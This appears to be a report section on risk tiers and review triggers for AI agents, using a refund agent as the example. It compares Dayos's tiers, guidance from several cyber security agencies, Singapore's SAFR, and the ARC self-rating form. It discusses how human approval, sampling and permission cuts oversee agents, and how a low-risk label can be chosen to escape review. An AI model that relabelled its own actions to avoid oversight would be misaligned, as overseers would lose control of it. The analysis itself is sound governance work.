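| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer |
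| 2 | 30% | Correcting links between systems | Propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, permission modifications | Nothing |

Granting an access request normally modifies someone's permissions, so the same change could arguably belong in the lowest tier or the highest. Dayos treats everything in tier 1 as fully reversible. It can withdraw access granted by mistake, but the person will still know what they read in the meantime. The agent also reads each request and decides whether to resolve it or pass it on, so a misread request could end up in the wrong tier. A dollar limit is safer in this respect because the payment software can enforce it without interpreting anything.

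At Dayos, a designated reviewer applies the sampling trigger by auditing a selection of tier 1 actions every two weeks. The case study reports that the agent saved $121,000 a year in software licences, but it doesn't report how many actions the reviewer checks or how many mistakes the audits have found.

### Who decides, according to the cyber security agencies

Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are more explicit about who should label an action. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published by the Australian Signals Directorate, they recommend that a system's designers or operators decide when an action needs human approval and never delegate this decision to the agent. They want the classification to reflect the action's impact, likelihood and reversibility. The recommendation rules out agents labelling their own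 actions, but it still allows a company to label the actions of its own agent.

The agencies recommend versions of several triggers. Permissions should shrink automatically when an agent behaves unexpectedly, and any authority an agent delegates should have an expiry date. Operators should give priority to reviewing high-risk incidents, including cases where a person or an automatic safeguard stopped an action, which would cover near misses. They should also compare the agent's current objectives with an approved baseline. This is close to the doubling rule, except that the baseline covers objectives instead of spending.

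The same guidance and a July statement from ASD (2026) both recommend giving agents more autonomy in stages. This is sensible because a company learns from each stage, but the shop could describe all five increases in its refund limit as gradual expansion. The agencies want continuous evaluation to decide whether an agent gains or loses authority. In the example, this would help only if the evaluation tested refunds near the new limit, not just the smaller ones the agent had already handled.

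The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This advice unintentionally makes a low-risk label more valuable. A company that wants an agent to pay refunds can follow the advice either by leaving refunds to people or by labelling them low risk.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also issued interim guidance in August. Heaton (2026) explains in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* that organisations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, then apply stronger controls as autonomy rises. That decision covers the agent as a whole, so the shop would still need a separate rule to distinguish a $5 refund from a $380 one.

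The Monetary Authority of Singapore and the financial industry have proposed SAFR, a framework that covers individual agent actions at financial companies. According to Fintech News Singapore, companies would authorise an agent's actions, send some to a person and record the decision before the agent acts. The examples include payments, trading orders and credit approvals. The framework creates no obligations, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a sign of future rules.

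### The refund agent under published risk tiers

Under ARC, the self-rating form from Liu and colleagues, the company that uses the agent assigns the label. The form also lists several triggers for reviewing it, including changes in the agent's capabilities, new integrations and wider access to data.

However, none of ARC's twelve dimensions measures money, so the shop's agent would get the same score with a $50 limit as with a $380 limit. The company would have to decide whether a higher limit counts as a change in capabilities. If it applied the form strictly, the agent would be high-risk from the start, whatever the limit. Liu and colleagues' medium rating for payment agents depends partly on treating their actions as fully reversible, while IMDA treats payments as irreversible. A shop can ask for its money back after a wrong refund, but the customer may refuse, so IMDA's view is closer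 to the truth here.

Younesi's tiers also don't account for the amount, since any action that touches money is at least R2. OpenAI's guide, however, advises developers to consider how much money is at stake when they rate a tool. If the shop followed that advice, it would have a reason to rate the refund tool again each time the limit rose, but it could still compare the new limit only with the previous one.

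### Tested and untested rules

Nobody appears to have tested any of these rules as a way to decide when to review an agent's risk label. The existing evidence comes from other fields or from companies that use a similar rule but haven't published results.

| Status | Rules |
|---|---|
| Tested in a field experiment, but only together with other changes | Random rechecks with consequences for the labeller, in Gujarat's pollution audits |
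| In use for agents, with no published results | A cap on totals at Terminal 3; approvals that expire at Tencent; regular sampling at Dayos |
| Recommended in official guidance | Reviews after changes, anomalies and near misses; automatic cuts in permissions |
| Proposed only | A full review above double the original limit; a review when volume doubles; suspending the label for the next 101 refunds |

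The figure of 299 follows from probability, but each company has to measure the share of mislabelled refunds that a checker recognises. The factor of two in the doubling rule is a judgement. With a factor of three, the first full review would come one step later, at $168.75. The shop could compare the two factors by replaying a year of past refunds under each and counting the reviews it would have added and the wrong payments it would have stopped.
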